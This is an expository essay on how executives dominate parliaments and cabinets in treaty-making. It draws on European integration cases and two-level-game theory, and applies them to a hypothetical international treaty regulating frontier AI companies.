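# Democratic accountability and executive dominance in international AI treaty-making

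## What does it mean to hold a government accountable for a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them under international law. Governments negotiate treaties, and in most countries parliament must then approve at least the important ones. By then the text is usually final, and the negotiators who settled it answer to voters in different countries. Lawyers and political philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over how well this arrangement fits representative government. Its critics worry about executive dominance, a lasting advantage of the government, and often of its head, over parliament in deciding policy.

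A frontier AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems. It might cap the computing power that companies use to train a system, require safety tests before release, or let foreign inspectors into data centres. Without a treaty, a parliament could regulate most of this by ordinary statute, after debating and amending the text line by line.

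### The stages of a treaty

Most treaties pass through nine stages. The deciding body varies with the constitution, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Stage | Parliamentary systems | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to negotiate | Government | President | Council of Ministers, on a recommendation from the Commission |
| Negotiating mandate | Government, in some countries after consulting a parliamentary committee | President; for trade deals Congress has at times set objectives by statute | Council |
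| Talks | Ministers and officials | President's appointees | Usually the Commission |
| Signature | Government | President or a delegate | Council authorises it |
| Parliamentary approval | Parliament, for some or all treaties | Two-thirds of the Senate, a majority of both houses, or no vote, depending on the legal form | European Parliament, for most treaties |
| Ratification | Government | President | Council |
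| Domestic legislation | Parliament, if the treaty needs it | Congress, if the treaty needs it | Council and European Parliament, if the treaty needs it |
| Amendment | As for a new treaty, unless the treaty has a simpler procedure | As for a new treaty, with the same exception | As for a new treaty, though the Council can let the negotiator accept some changes |
| Withdrawal | Government; in some countries parliament must agree | President, in practice | Council, in practice by the procedure for joining |

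The executive runs the first four stages almost alone. British ministers negotiate under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch and need no statute. Parliament has no systematic role during the talks, according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties*. The framers of the US Constitution expected the Senate to take part, hence the phrase "advice and consent". According to the legal scholar Robert Schütze, in *Parliamentary Democracy and International Treaties*, one early encounter with the Senate as an adviser was enough to put presidents off consulting it, and in 1936 the Supreme Court declared that "into the field of negotiation the Senate cannot intrude". In the EU, the Council, which represents the national governments, adopts the negotiating mandate, the instructions or limits that bind the negotiators. The European Parliament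 can neither propose a treaty nor join the talks, although it has a right to full information throughout.

Parliamentary approval is a separate act that comes before ratification, the state's formal consent to be bound. The executive ratifies treaties, even in the United States, where people often credit ratification to the Senate. In evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025), Arabella Lang, a public lawyer who worked on treaties as a House of Commons official, cited a 2019 count in which 148 of 185 constitutions required parliament's consent for some or all treaties.

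Britain is unusual in not requiring parliament to vote for a treaty before it is ratified. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays the treaty before parliament and may ratify it after 21 sitting days unless either house votes against it. If the House of Lords objects, the minister can still ratify the treaty after explaining why. If the Commons objects, the minister must wait another 21 sitting days after giving an explanation, and the Commons can then object again. The Commons has never used this power, according to Lord Goldsmith's *Treaty scrutiny* (2025), which summarises an inquiry he led as chair of the Lords committee.

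The European Parliament has more power over treaties, since most EU treaties need its consent. Schütze points to one large exception, agreements under the common foreign and security policy, where the Parliament's right to be consulted is in practice a right to be informed. This could matter for AI, because a treaty that set safety rules for commercial products would probably need the Parliament's consent, while one that governments framed purely as security policy would not.

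A country is "monist" if a ratified treaty takes effect there directly and "dualist" if parliament must first turn it into domestic law. British governments have long argued that dualism protects parliament because members can debate and vote on the implementing statute. This argument is weak because, as Goldsmith replies, many treaties need no new statute, and when one is needed, the treaty has already settled the policy. Mario Mendez, a law professor who appeared alongside Lang, gave the example of the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain joined without a parliamentary debate or implementing legislation, on the view that British law already complied, and then had to change its law over the following decades in response to rulings. Sweden is also dualist, but its parliament approved the convention.

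There are fewer rules on leaving a treaty than on joining one, and the US Constitution has none on leaving. Verdier and Versteeg's *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* surveyed 101 countries between 1815 and 2013 and found that several had recently stopped the executive from withdrawing without parliament's approval. Courts have sometimes imposed the same limit. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without asking parliament first, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal.

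### Binding and non-binding agreements

Governments can avoid most of these stages by choosing a non-binding instrument, which is a political commitment between governments that creates no duty in international law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), such commitments do not change existing legal powers and obligations, but they can carry significant moral weight, and they range from loose statements to detailed and lasting arrangements. The text of a non-binding instrument may therefore look much like a treaty.

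The British statute covers only agreements that bind under international law, so a minister who signs a memorandum of understanding need not show it to parliament. In the House of Lords debate *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* (2026), Goldsmith complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its importance, and that the government often chooses the form. The Home Office frequently uses non-binding arrangements for returning migrants. Britain's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda began as a non-binding arrangement and only later became a treaty. The government has promised parliament "appropriate and timely information" about significant non-binding commitments, but one member answered that information is not scrutiny. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee had asked for a central public registry of non-binding instruments in *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*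 (2025), the report under debate.

US practice also distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, which presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Executive agreements still bind the country internationally, and they account for the great majority of US agreements.

### Why constitutions left treaties to the executive

Early constitutional writers treated treaty-making as part of the power to make war and peace. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it belonged to the king, and that nobody else in the kingdom could legally delay or annul what the king had agreed. Even Rousseau, who championed popular sovereignty, thought foreign policy was beyond the people's grasp. Alexander Hamilton gave the most practical reasons when he defended excluding the US House of Representatives from treaty-making. He argued that foreign affairs demanded secrecy, speed and steady views,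 and that a large and changeable assembly could provide none of them. He also objected to the expense of convening members so often, though this objection carries less weight today.

The arguments for executive control suited alliances and peace settlements. In the nineteenth century, governments began to use treaties for tariffs, river navigation and intellectual property, which parliaments had fought to control at home. The French liberal Benjamin Constant warned early on that if a king could bind the people to clauses on their internal affairs, his ambassadors would become the country's real legislature. Belgium's constitution of 1831 required parliament's assent to certain classes of treaty, and the German constitution of 1871 did the same for treaties on matters of imperial legislation. Schütze concludes that the old case for executive control is hardly convincing now that so many treaties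 function as legislation.

That seems right for a trade agreement, but less clearly so for a frontier AI treaty. Such a treaty would regulate private companies, as a statute does. It would also depend, like an arms control agreement, on intelligence about rivals and on bargaining positions that negotiators want to keep secret. Hamilton's reasons would apply to the parts that require secrecy, and Constant's objection to the parts that regulate companies.

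Verdier and Versteeg found a sustained trend over two centuries towards formal parliamentary involvement in treaty-making, and suggest that it is a response to the growing reach of treaties into domestic law. But a formal right of approval is poor evidence of democratic influence. Verdier and Versteeg's earlier study, *International Law in National Legal Systems* (2015), found a correlation of only 0.06 between democracy and a requirement of prior legislative approval. Autocracies hold approval votes too. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) extended the data to 108 countries and traced most of these rules to a few Western European models that spread through colonial rule and usually survived independence.

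### Three relations of power

People who complain about executive dominance often fail to distinguish three relationships: between a government and its parliament, between a head of government and the cabinet, and between the states that negotiate a treaty and those that don't. A treaty can shift power in one of these relationships without changing the others.

The balance between government and parliament is hard to measure. In *Executive-Legislative Relations*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012) compared 36 democracies mainly by the average life of a cabinet, reasoning that a cabinet that lasts is likely to dominate its parliament. Britain scores 8.12 on this index of executive dominance and Germany 3.80, against a mean of 5.35. Cabinet life means little in a presidential system, so Lijphart set those scores by judgment, giving France 8.00 and the United States 4.00. The index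 correlates moderately with two others built from formal rules (−0.43 and −0.45, negative because those two measure parliament's strength). But it describes politics as a whole, and a US president has far more freedom in foreign policy than a score of 4.00 suggests.

A government can dominate foreign policy without defeating parliament, because members may willingly leave it to ministers. They may do so because negotiators need room to manoeuvre and voters seldom reward attention to the subject. *Legislatures and Foreign Policy*, by the political scientist Tapio Raunio, sets out this explanation alongside a rival one, in which international bargaining itself shields governments from control. Raunio thinks both accounts underrate parliaments, and mentions the Turkish assembly's refusal in March 2003 to let the United States use Turkey as an air base for the Iraq war.

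Lijphart observes that the most important decisions in a parliamentary system belong to the cabinet as a whole, whereas a president can decide against the advice of every cabinet member. A prime minister who personally settles a treaty at a summit therefore takes more decision-making power from the cabinet than a president does, since a president's cabinet had little to begin with.

Only a few countries host the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and those countries could negotiate a frontier AI treaty among themselves. The treaty would also affect people elsewhere. Their parliaments could question their own ministers, but those ministers would have had no part in the talks. Stronger parliaments in the negotiating states would not help people elsewhere much.

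### Accountability and control

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) provides the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

For a treaty, the actor is usually a minister and the forum is parliament, though courts, auditors and voters can also be forums. The minister informs parliament by supplying the text and, in Britain, a memorandum with the government's reasons for ratifying. The minister must also justify the government's decisions, for instance by explaining why the negotiators gave way on inspections. Parliament then passes judgment in a committee report or a vote. Consequences range from bad publicity to a forced resignation. Some scholars leave consequences out of the definition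 of accountability. Bovens includes them because a minister who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information, though the possibility is enough and parliament need not punish anyone.

By this standard, publishing a treaty makes a government transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular has the job of questioning the government. Consulting citizens or companies before the talks is not enough either, because the minister owes them no explanation afterwards.

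Control is the power to change a decision, while accountability is the power to judge it afterwards. The two overlap. Bovens classes accountability as one form of control and counts a veto among its possible consequences, and a minister who expects hard questions may change course before anyone asks them. But a parliament can have the power to judge without the power to change the decision. In Blackstone's account, parliament could impeach ministers who had advised a bad treaty but had no power over the treaty itself. In January 2024 the House of Lords voted against the Rwanda agreement, the only time it has opposed a treaty, but the government was legally free to override the vote. When parliament votes on a finished text that it cannot amend, it controls whether the country joins but not the terms.

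Treaties also worsen what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who was responsible for a decision many people contributed to. Several governments wrote the text, and each can blame the others for an unpopular clause. Dismissing the minister does not cancel the treaty, which binds the next government until the country withdraws. Elections are also an imprecise remedy. The US legal scholar Oona Hathaway, whom Schütze quotes, observed that voters may dislike a president's international agreements and still re-elect the president for handling the economy well.

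## How does negotiating abroad strengthen leaders at home?

Opponents at home have much less room to change a policy that the government has already agreed with foreign governments than one it takes through parliament as a bill. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, built a general theory on this difference. He argued that governments gave up some freedom of action abroad but gained power over parliaments and lobbies at home, and that this gain was one of their reasons for cooperating. Many scholars of European integration at the time believed instead that national governments were losing power to both Brussels and the regions.

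### The leader as an agent

The theory starts from the principal-agent model, which economists use to describe someone who acts for others and knows more about the job than they do. The agent here is the executive, meaning the head of government or the responsible minister. The principals are the people at home whose support the executive may need, including members of parliament, parties, interest groups, civil servants, voters and other cabinet ministers. Slack is the executive's room to depart from what the principals want.

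The principals can threaten to block a policy, or to punish the executive afterwards by voting against it at an election or leaving the coalition. To carry out either threat, they need a procedure and enough knowledge to notice that the executive has strayed. Moravcsik therefore divides political power into four resources: initiative and institutions, which concern procedure, and information and ideas, which concern what people know and believe. Negotiating abroad changes the balance at home only if it shifts some of these resources between the executive and its principals. He expects it to favour the executive on all four, because constitutions put the executive in charge of foreign relations and because international organisations, which executives set up, deal mostly with executives.

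Initiative is control over what comes up for decision. In a domestic debate, an opposition party can propose its own bill and a committee can redraft the government's. A treaty rarely has a rival draft, since opponents who want different terms would have to persuade foreign governments to start again. Reopening the talks takes time and may wreck the agreement, especially if the text contains many compromises. Parliament can therefore only accept or reject the finished text. The executive can choose the agreement it prefers among those that would pass, and submit it when public support is high. It can also keep a proposal off the agenda by blocking it during the talks, where there is no public debate and little political risk.

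In this theory, institutions are the procedures by which a country formally adopts a policy. The executive can often avoid them by its choice of legal form, as with Britain's non-binding arrangements. Moravcsik's clearest case is the European Monetary System, a scheme to limit exchange-rate movements that the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt and the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing designed in 1978. European leaders adopted it as a resolution of the European Council, their regular summit, so it needed neither a vote in parliament nor review by a constitutional court. Alain Prate, a French central banker who took part in the talks, said the leaders had worried that officials, members of parliament and judges might obstruct ratification.

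Opponents who cannot block an agreement can still threaten to punish the government, but voters and lobbies seldom abandon a government over one treaty. By the next election, the agreement may have produced benefits that win some of its critics over. Opponents can also call for leaving the international organisation, but that provokes everyone who values the organisation for other reasons.

The executive has an information advantage because it takes part in the negotiations. Negotiators exchange technical knowledge about what different policies would do, and they learn which terms the other governments would have accepted. The second kind of information is harder for parliament to get, since a committee can hire an economist to assess a treaty but cannot easily find out whether the minister could have obtained a better one. A government can therefore present its own choices as foreign demands.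 Moravcsik reports that when the French government wanted to cut steel production in the 1980s, its permanent representative in Brussels, Jacques Leprette, quietly told the European Commission that Paris wanted to lay off 3,000 workers around Longwy and that it was "up to you to do it". Former national representatives also testified that ministers sometimes found it useful to lose a vote in Brussels, because they could then blame their foreign colleagues.

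Ideas are the justifications that people will accept for a policy. An international agreement lets the executive defend an unpopular measure as a contribution to peace or to the country's standing, and foreign leaders will repeat the argument. When Schmidt and Giscard met at Aachen to settle the principles of the European Monetary System, they agreed terms that put the heavier burden of adjustment on France. They also visited the throne of Charlemagne, and Giscard told the press that the emperor's spirit had perhaps "brooded over us". The value of such appeals depends heavily on the audience. European symbolism helped governments in France and Italy to defend austerity, but it was of little use in Britain, where Margaret Thatcher repeatedly refused to join the system's exchange-rate mechanism, saying that membership would restrict her freedom of manoeuvre.

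### Executive cartels

Leaders who negotiate with each other can also strengthen each other at home. Moravcsik calls such a group an "executive cartel", comparing it to firms that agree to limit competition. The members recognise only one another as representatives of their countries, meet in private, and support one another's account of what an agreement is for. If the leaders of all the main countries in a forum give the same justification for a policy, people at home find it very hard to challenge.

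Slack also makes agreements easier to reach. If a trade agreement would help consumers a little and hurt one industry badly, the industry will fight it and most consumers will not notice. A leader with enough slack can sign anyway instead of giving way to the industry. Moravcsik also predicts that leaders will sometimes accept international limits without any concession from abroad, because the limits free them from opponents at home.

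His example is Belgium's decision to join the European Coal and Steel Community in the early 1950s. Belgian coal mines were among the least efficient in the six member countries, and the coal and steel producers opposed the treaty. The government supported it anyway. It had wanted to rationalise the mines, but opposition from Wallonia had stopped it. The treaty brought in money, much of it German, to ease the adjustment. It also created a supranational High Authority that the government could blame. If Belgium had been bargaining only for its coal industry, joining would have made little sense. The example is suggestive, though Belgium also had strong geopolitical reasons to join, and it is hard to know how much the domestic ones added.

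Moravcsik thinks this is not necessarily bad for democracy. Small, well-organised groups often have more influence over governments than the general public does, so a leader they cannot easily reach may serve the public better. He therefore calls the EU's democratic deficit a dilemma rather than a problem. The argument is reasonable for tariff cuts, where the losers are usually concentrated and the winners dispersed. But a leader who is harder for lobbies to influence is also harder for the public to influence, and nothing in the model requires the leader's preferences to be closer to the public's than parliament's are.

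The theory predicts that executives gain little if the constitution gives them no more freedom in foreign policy than at home, or if domestic groups have their own access to the international organisation. Large groups with strong views, such as farmers, can keep their influence whatever the executive tries. Moravcsik also suspects that executives concentrate power through big decisions and then gradually lose it over the following years, which would make their advantage less lasting than executive dominance implies. Phelan raises a more basic objection, that European elites already controlled initiative, institutions and information at home for reasons unrelated to integration. A parliament that is weak after a treaty may have been just as weak before it, so only a comparison over time can show whether the treaty made a difference.

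### Tied hands

An older argument, from the economist Thomas Schelling, holds that a leader should welcome a demanding parliament because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If Congress has fixed the US negotiating position by law, and the other side can see this, it has no reason to press the American negotiator for more, as it would press one who was free to concede. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw the idea borne out during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

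In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) made this part of a broader account of international bargaining as a "two-level game". He pictured each leader at two tables, an international one with foreign leaders and a domestic one with party figures, members of parliament, officials and interest groups. Any agreement has to satisfy both tables. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs in order to take effect, so a trade union can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate, just as parliament can by voting against it.

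A negotiator's win-set is all the agreements that would be accepted at home. Since the same text has to pass in every country, an agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, because the other side can push for the least favorable terms that would still be accepted at home. A small win-set strengthens the negotiator, unless it is so small that no overlap remains. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. Putnam contrasts this with the talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and the two countries eventually went to war.

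A leader who is constrained at home may also sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Foreign governments that fear this will ask for more in return for signing, or won't sign at all. Governments tend to be poor judges of one another's domestic politics, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face at home, and their counterparts have a reason not to believe them. A negotiator for an entrenched dictatorship will have particular trouble convincing them, since everybody knows that the dictator can ignore the opposition.

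A leader can be constrained at home without being politically weak. *Bargaining Power in the European Council* (Tallberg, 2007) draws on 33 interviews, 13 of them with current or former heads of government and foreign ministers. The interviewees said that leaders in political trouble lost influence at summits, and cited the French president Jacques Chirac after French voters rejected the EU's draft constitution. But there was little sign that a weak position in parliament generally had the same effect; leaders of broad coalitions, for instance, did not necessarily fare worse. A leader can bargain by pointing to terms that parliament would reject, whereas a leader who may soon be out of office is a less useful ally.

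Moravcsik accepts Schelling's logic that tied hands can help a negotiator, but thinks leaders seldom act on it. In his reading of the case studies, leaders guard their freedom of action and try to loosen the constraints on them, which he calls "cutting slack". He expects this when a leader cares more about getting an agreement than about how the countries divide the gains, and interest groups at home care more about the division. A leader who can do without an agreement and wants the best possible terms has more use for tied hands. A strict parliament may still improve the terms for a leader who never asked to be constrained. Humphreys modelled the problem formally and found that the effect depends on the issue. In the model, negotiators gain from divisions on their own side on issues where the negotiators disagree, and from unity where they agree.

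### A numerical example

A numerical example makes it easier to see how the two theories fit together. Suppose governments are negotiating how strictly to regulate AI companies, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100. The no-deal outcome is 0, because no country will regulate its own companies while foreign rivals go unregulated. Parliament's ideal is 30, and it will accept any agreement at least as close to 30 as the no-deal outcome is, so its win-set runs from 0 to 60. The leader's ideal is 55. The foreign governments will accept anything from 40 to 80.

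An agreement has to fall between 40 and 60 to pass everywhere. If parliament could write the rule for all the countries, it would choose 30. The foreign governments would refuse that, so the best parliament could get is 40. But the leader does the negotiating and brings home 55. Parliament dislikes 55 but votes yes, because 55 is only 25 points from its ideal and no deal is 30 points away.

The agreement is 25 points from what parliament wanted. Ten of those points, from 30 to 40, were needed to reach a deal with foreign governments, and even a perfectly loyal negotiator would have had to concede them. The other 15, from 40 to 55, come from the leader's discretion. Compared with no deal, an agreement at 40 would have brought parliament 20 points closer to its ideal, but the actual agreement brings it only 5 points closer, so the leader's choice took away three-quarters of what parliament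 could have gained from the treaty.

Only 15 of the 25 points reflect executive dominance, since parliament could not have avoided the first 10 without giving up the treaty. A minister who blames foreign governments for all 25 is therefore wrong, but parliament may be unable to prove it. Parliament can read the final figure of 55 but cannot see that the foreign governments would have accepted 40, and they have no reason to reveal this if they prefer 55 themselves. The executive's advantage in information and the cartel among leaders do the most damage to accountability here, because parliament cannot judge the leader's conduct without knowing which other terms were available.

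The 15 points are a loss to parliament, but not necessarily to voters. If members prefer 30 because companies lobbied them, and most voters would prefer 50, the leader's agreement is closer to public opinion than the one parliament wanted. If voters also prefer 30, the leader has overridden voters as well as parliament.

The example so far lets the leader choose among all the terms that would pass. Now suppose the foreign governments can dictate terms and want 80. The leader would accept, since 80 is 25 points from the leader's ideal and no deal, at 0, is 55 points away. The result is therefore 80 unless the deal needs a vote in parliament, in which case the foreign governments can get no more than 60, because parliament would reject anything stricter.

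| Who settles the terms | Result | Distance from parliament's ideal | Distance from the leader's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, if it could write the rule for everyone | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Parliament, within what foreign governments accept | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| The leader, with a vote in parliament | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Foreign governments, with a vote in parliament | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Foreign governments, without a vote | 80 | 50 | 25 |

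When foreign governments dictate the terms, the leader wants to be constrained, because parliament would veto anything above 60. A mandate forbidding anything above 55 would be even better for the leader, but one forbidding anything above 35 would make agreement impossible. A leader whose ideal was 70 and who controlled the terms would want a looser constraint, since parliament's vote would hold the result to 60. Leaders therefore have no fixed preference for strong or weak parliaments. They want a constraint that stops foreign governments from moving the agreement away from the leader's ideal but lets the leader move it closer. Moravcsik similarly notes that executives need slack only in the direction in which they want policy to move.

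What happens without a deal matters as much as the vote. Putnam observes that the less people at home would suffer from having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. If domestic law already set a rule of 20 that would continue without a treaty, parliament would accept only 20 to 40, and the leader would have to negotiate exactly 40. The leader would lose the 15 points of discretion even though parliament's formal powers had not changed. If existing law stood at 25, parliament would accept only 25 to 35 and there would be no treaty.

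Real parliaments are divided, so giving parliament a single ideal point is a simplification. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B. 45 per cent of members prefer A to no deal and no deal to B, while another 45 per cent prefer B to no deal and no deal to A. The remaining 10 per cent like B best but would take A over no deal. In a straight choice, B beats A by 55 to 45. But each agreement also beats no deal by 55 to 45, so a leader who prefers A can negotiate it, put it to a take-it-or-leave-it vote, and win. If 90 per cent of members preferred A to no deal and no deal to B, only A could pass. A divided parliament can thus give a leader more choice than a united one, even under the same voting rules.

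### Why heads of government gain more than ministries

So far "the leader" could be any minister who negotiates, because Moravcsik's definition of the executive covers a trade minister as well as a prime minister. He adds that who dominates depends on the country, and that chief executives are stronger in centralised cabinets such as Britain's or France's than in Germany's. But he also counts other cabinet ministers among the constraints on the executive, so a prime minister can use a negotiation to escape constraints from colleagues as well as from parliament.

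Large agreements usually affect several departments. In the US preparations for the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. Putnam notes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually takes the most extreme position, so a package built from each department's first choice will almost certainly fail abroad. Somebody has to decide how much mining to give up for better access to sea lanes, and neither department has the authority, or much inclination, to trade away its own interest for the other's.

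The Bonn summit of 1978 shows how much a head of government can gain from such a package. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and the Europeans wanted the United States to import less oil. Chancellor Schmidt agreed to extra spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of German national income, President Carter promised to lift controls on US oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Putnam's research suggests that each promise already had supporters inside the government that made it, but too few to win at home. Officials in Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the central bank and his coalition partners opposed it. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers knew that he had let other leaders push him into a policy he wanted.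 American negotiators had also occasionally invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil.

The deal could work without anyone in these countries changing their mind about the policy itself. Some opponents of higher oil prices, for example, might accept them in return for more jobs in export industries, but those jobs depended on faster growth in Germany, which Congress could not legislate. Only an international agreement could offer that exchange, and the heads of government at Bonn controlled its terms.

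Cross-cutting questions tend to move up to leaders for the same reason. James and Copeland (2014) attributed the European Council's growing involvement in the details of EU economic reform partly to how the reforms created winners and losers at home and tied separate policy fields together. Ministers sometimes hand over the decision willingly. According to The Loop's *What The Economist magazine's coverage reveals about the European Council*, the magazine noticed early on that summits tempted ministers to avoid responsibility by pushing issues "upstairs".

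Foreign governments have reason to prefer negotiating with a head of government, who has more favours to offer wavering supporters and more goodwill to draw on than a junior minister, and is therefore more likely to get a deal approved at home. Putnam points out that this also makes heads of government easier to pressure, and that a country might in theory drive a harder bargain by sending "a mere clerk", though its partners would then probably refuse to negotiate. Summits also bring publicity, which gives a leader an advantage over rivals at home even when the meeting achieves little.

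Leaders can use summits to bypass other officials, as Chancellor Schmidt did with the European Monetary System. The president of the German central bank, who was sceptical of monetary cooperation, normally joined cabinet discussions of important economic questions. Schmidt kept him out, ran the policy through a small team in the chancellor's office until July 1978, and told him about the completed plan only in the last days before a summit in Bremen. Moravcsik reports that once the summit had approved the plan, the leaders passed it to the official committees they had bypassed, with instructions to work out the details without changing the fundamentals.

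The European Council grew out of this way of working. Leaders created it in 1974, at first as an informal gathering to which each brought a single assistant. Edward Heath, a former British prime minister, recalled that its main purpose was to let leaders propose compromises that ministers, officials or domestic groups might otherwise block. Tallberg's interviewees described meetings that still kept leaders apart from their civil servants, to make concessions easier, and where nobody took official notes. To learn what its prime minister conceded in such a meeting, a parliament has to rely largely on the prime minister's account and on the published conclusions, which officials have mostly drafted in advance.

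Negotiating abroad can strengthen leaders at home by changing who works for them. A leader who bargains in person needs authority to commit the whole government, and needs staff to prepare the deal and follow it up. Executive dominance requires a lasting advantage, and these staff provide one because they remain after the summit, which lasts only a day or two.

The EU tried to improve its preparations in 2002, when leaders agreed that ambassadors and foreign ministers should settle most of the agenda before each summit. Two years later ten new countries joined, and with more than 50 people in a meeting, each leader had perhaps five minutes to speak. Most of the bargaining moved to the weeks beforehand, but according to officials in Brussels and the national capitals, the prime ministers' own EU advisers took it over and the foreign ministers lost influence. Lars Danielsson, who had advised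 the Swedish prime minister Göran Persson, described "a very, very tight network" between the leaders' offices. Danielsson belonged to that network and might have exaggerated its importance, but Claas Knoop, a senior diplomat at Germany's mission to the EU, gave Tallberg much the same account. Knoop said the advisers were in almost daily contact and reached nearly every agreement before the leaders met.

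In Finland and Sweden, prime ministers' offices used EU membership to take over the coordination of European policy from the foreign ministries. Johansson and Raunio (2010) describe this as a deliberate campaign by people who wanted a stronger prime minister. On this account, a country could join the EU and leave coordination with its foreign ministry if nobody in the leader's office was determined to move it.

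Leaders do not all gain equally. When a summit stalls, the country chairing it usually calls small side meetings, which tend to be limited to the large states whose agreement it needs most. A small country's prime minister may have taken European policy away from the foreign ministry but still be excluded while France, Germany and Britain settle the text. Tallberg's interviewees also described leaders who did not understand basic EU procedures, such as the Commission's sole right to propose many kinds of law. These leaders had taken the decision away from the specialists and had to negotiate without them in the room.

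## Has international cooperation weakened parliaments and cabinets in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from European integration, which has moved more decisions from national to international bodies than any other kind of cooperation. Moravcsik tested his theory on four episodes: the adjustment of the coal and steel industries, the Treaty of Rome, trade policy, and the European Monetary System. He chose them as hard cases because many scholars thought national executives were losing power faster in Europe than elsewhere, and in each episode he looked at the countries that faced the highest costs. He reasoned that if executives gained power even there, they probably did so in other organisations too. But all four episodes ended in cooperation, so they can show how leaders get past their opponents but not how often leaders succeed.

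### Four European decisions

In coal and steel, the opponents were mainly companies and the regions that depended on them. Belgium began to close its inefficient mines in earnest only after 1958, when European subsidies had nearly ended, so by then the treaty helped the government mainly by giving it political cover. France spent about 4 billion francs a year on steel subsidies between 1966 and 1981, and about 15 billion a year from 1981 to 1983. In 1984, amid bitter disputes between the economics and finance ministries, President François Mitterrand and his prime minister took over the policy. French representatives in Brussels then reversed their position and pressed for stricter European price rules. This is evidence that power moved from ministries to the president, but it is little help in judging whether parliament lost power.

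France's negotiation of the Treaty of Rome, which created the common market in 1957, is better evidence about both cabinet and parliament. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in early 1956, wanted to expose French industry to foreign competition. At one early meeting, 80 per cent of the ministers present had rejected the common market, and in April 1956 the economic ministries unanimously opposed it. Normally these ministries would have run much of the policy, and more than 500 advisory committees had a right to be heard. Mollet instead picked a small team of committed pro-Europeans, who reported to his chief of staff, Émile Noël. When ministries and businesses complained, Noël replied that the negotiators would take their concerns into account. Mollet and his foreign minister also used a parallel plan for nuclear cooperation, Euratom, as a "smokescreen", and the French press paid more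 attention to it than to the common market.

The National Assembly then had a single vote on a text that it could not realistically amend. The government gave only two weeks' notice of the vote and kept the economic ministers from speaking in the debate. Until the last few days, even some interested business groups could not get the details of the treaty.

French governments had been trying to liberalise trade for almost a decade, and domestic industries had stopped them each time. Moravcsik's evidence therefore comes close to a before-and-after test of the same policy in the same country. But French politics had also changed. Mollet's government contained no Gaullists, who had blocked open moves towards integration in the previous government, and he had purged his own party of many opponents of integration. Putting a policy into a treaty also did not guarantee success. The French parliament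 had rejected a plan for a common European army three years earlier.

Trade policy is the clearest example of parliaments losing a formal power. The European Community negotiated tariffs on its members' behalf, and Moravcsik found that governments had not submitted a single tariff agreement under the GATT, the main world trade agreement of the time, to national parliaments for a vote since the early 1960s. The European Parliament did not take over this role. Governments refused its demands to be consulted during two rounds of talks, partly because they did not want to weaken Europe's bargaining position.

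Parliaments later regained some of this power. Most EU treaties now need the European Parliament's consent. National ratification also survived for trade agreements that go beyond the EU's exclusive powers, although Moravcsik had thought it was under threat. Cope and colleagues give the example of Belgium's Walloons, who blocked the EU's trade deal with Canada in October 2016.

For several months, six of the nine heads of government did not know that the other three were still working on the plan for the European Monetary System. Parliaments had no vote on the system when leaders founded it, and they did not consider changes to it until the Maastricht Treaty, nearly fifteen years later.

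It is less clear that this secrecy changed economic policy. According to the studies Moravcsik reviewed, members of the system reduced inflation no faster than other countries, and lost no less growth and no fewer jobs in doing so. He concludes that the system mainly helped governments defend austerity they had already chosen. In late 1982 Mitterrand was inclined to leave, but he changed his mind when he learned that leaving would not ease the limits on French economic policy. He brought up European ideals only when he announced the outcome on television. The German central bank, which Chancellor Schmidt had bypassed, could not stop the system, but Phelan points out that the bank prevented any loosening of monetary policy, which was Schmidt's real aim.

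### Were executives already dominant?

Phelan compared European decisions with ordinary domestic ones and found much less difference than Moravcsik's examples suggest. Moravcsik notes, for instance, that the French National Assembly considered only 8 per cent of European directives, which are laws that member states must put into effect at home. Phelan replies that the French constitution lets the government make most economic regulations by decree, and that the government would use the same procedure if the idea had originated in France.

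Institutions that are powerful at home tend to keep their power over European policy. A directive on packaging waste required an expensive overhaul in Britain and only slight changes in Germany, yet Britain implemented it much sooner. The German government needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the regional governments, and had to make concessions on a related issue to get it.

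Phelan suggests that executive dominance at home may have made European integration possible, rather than resulted from it, because governments with disciplined parties and control of the parliamentary timetable could make European bargains and carry them out. He acknowledges some exceptions, such as a British statute of 1972 that allowed ministers to amend acts of parliament by order when European obligations required it.

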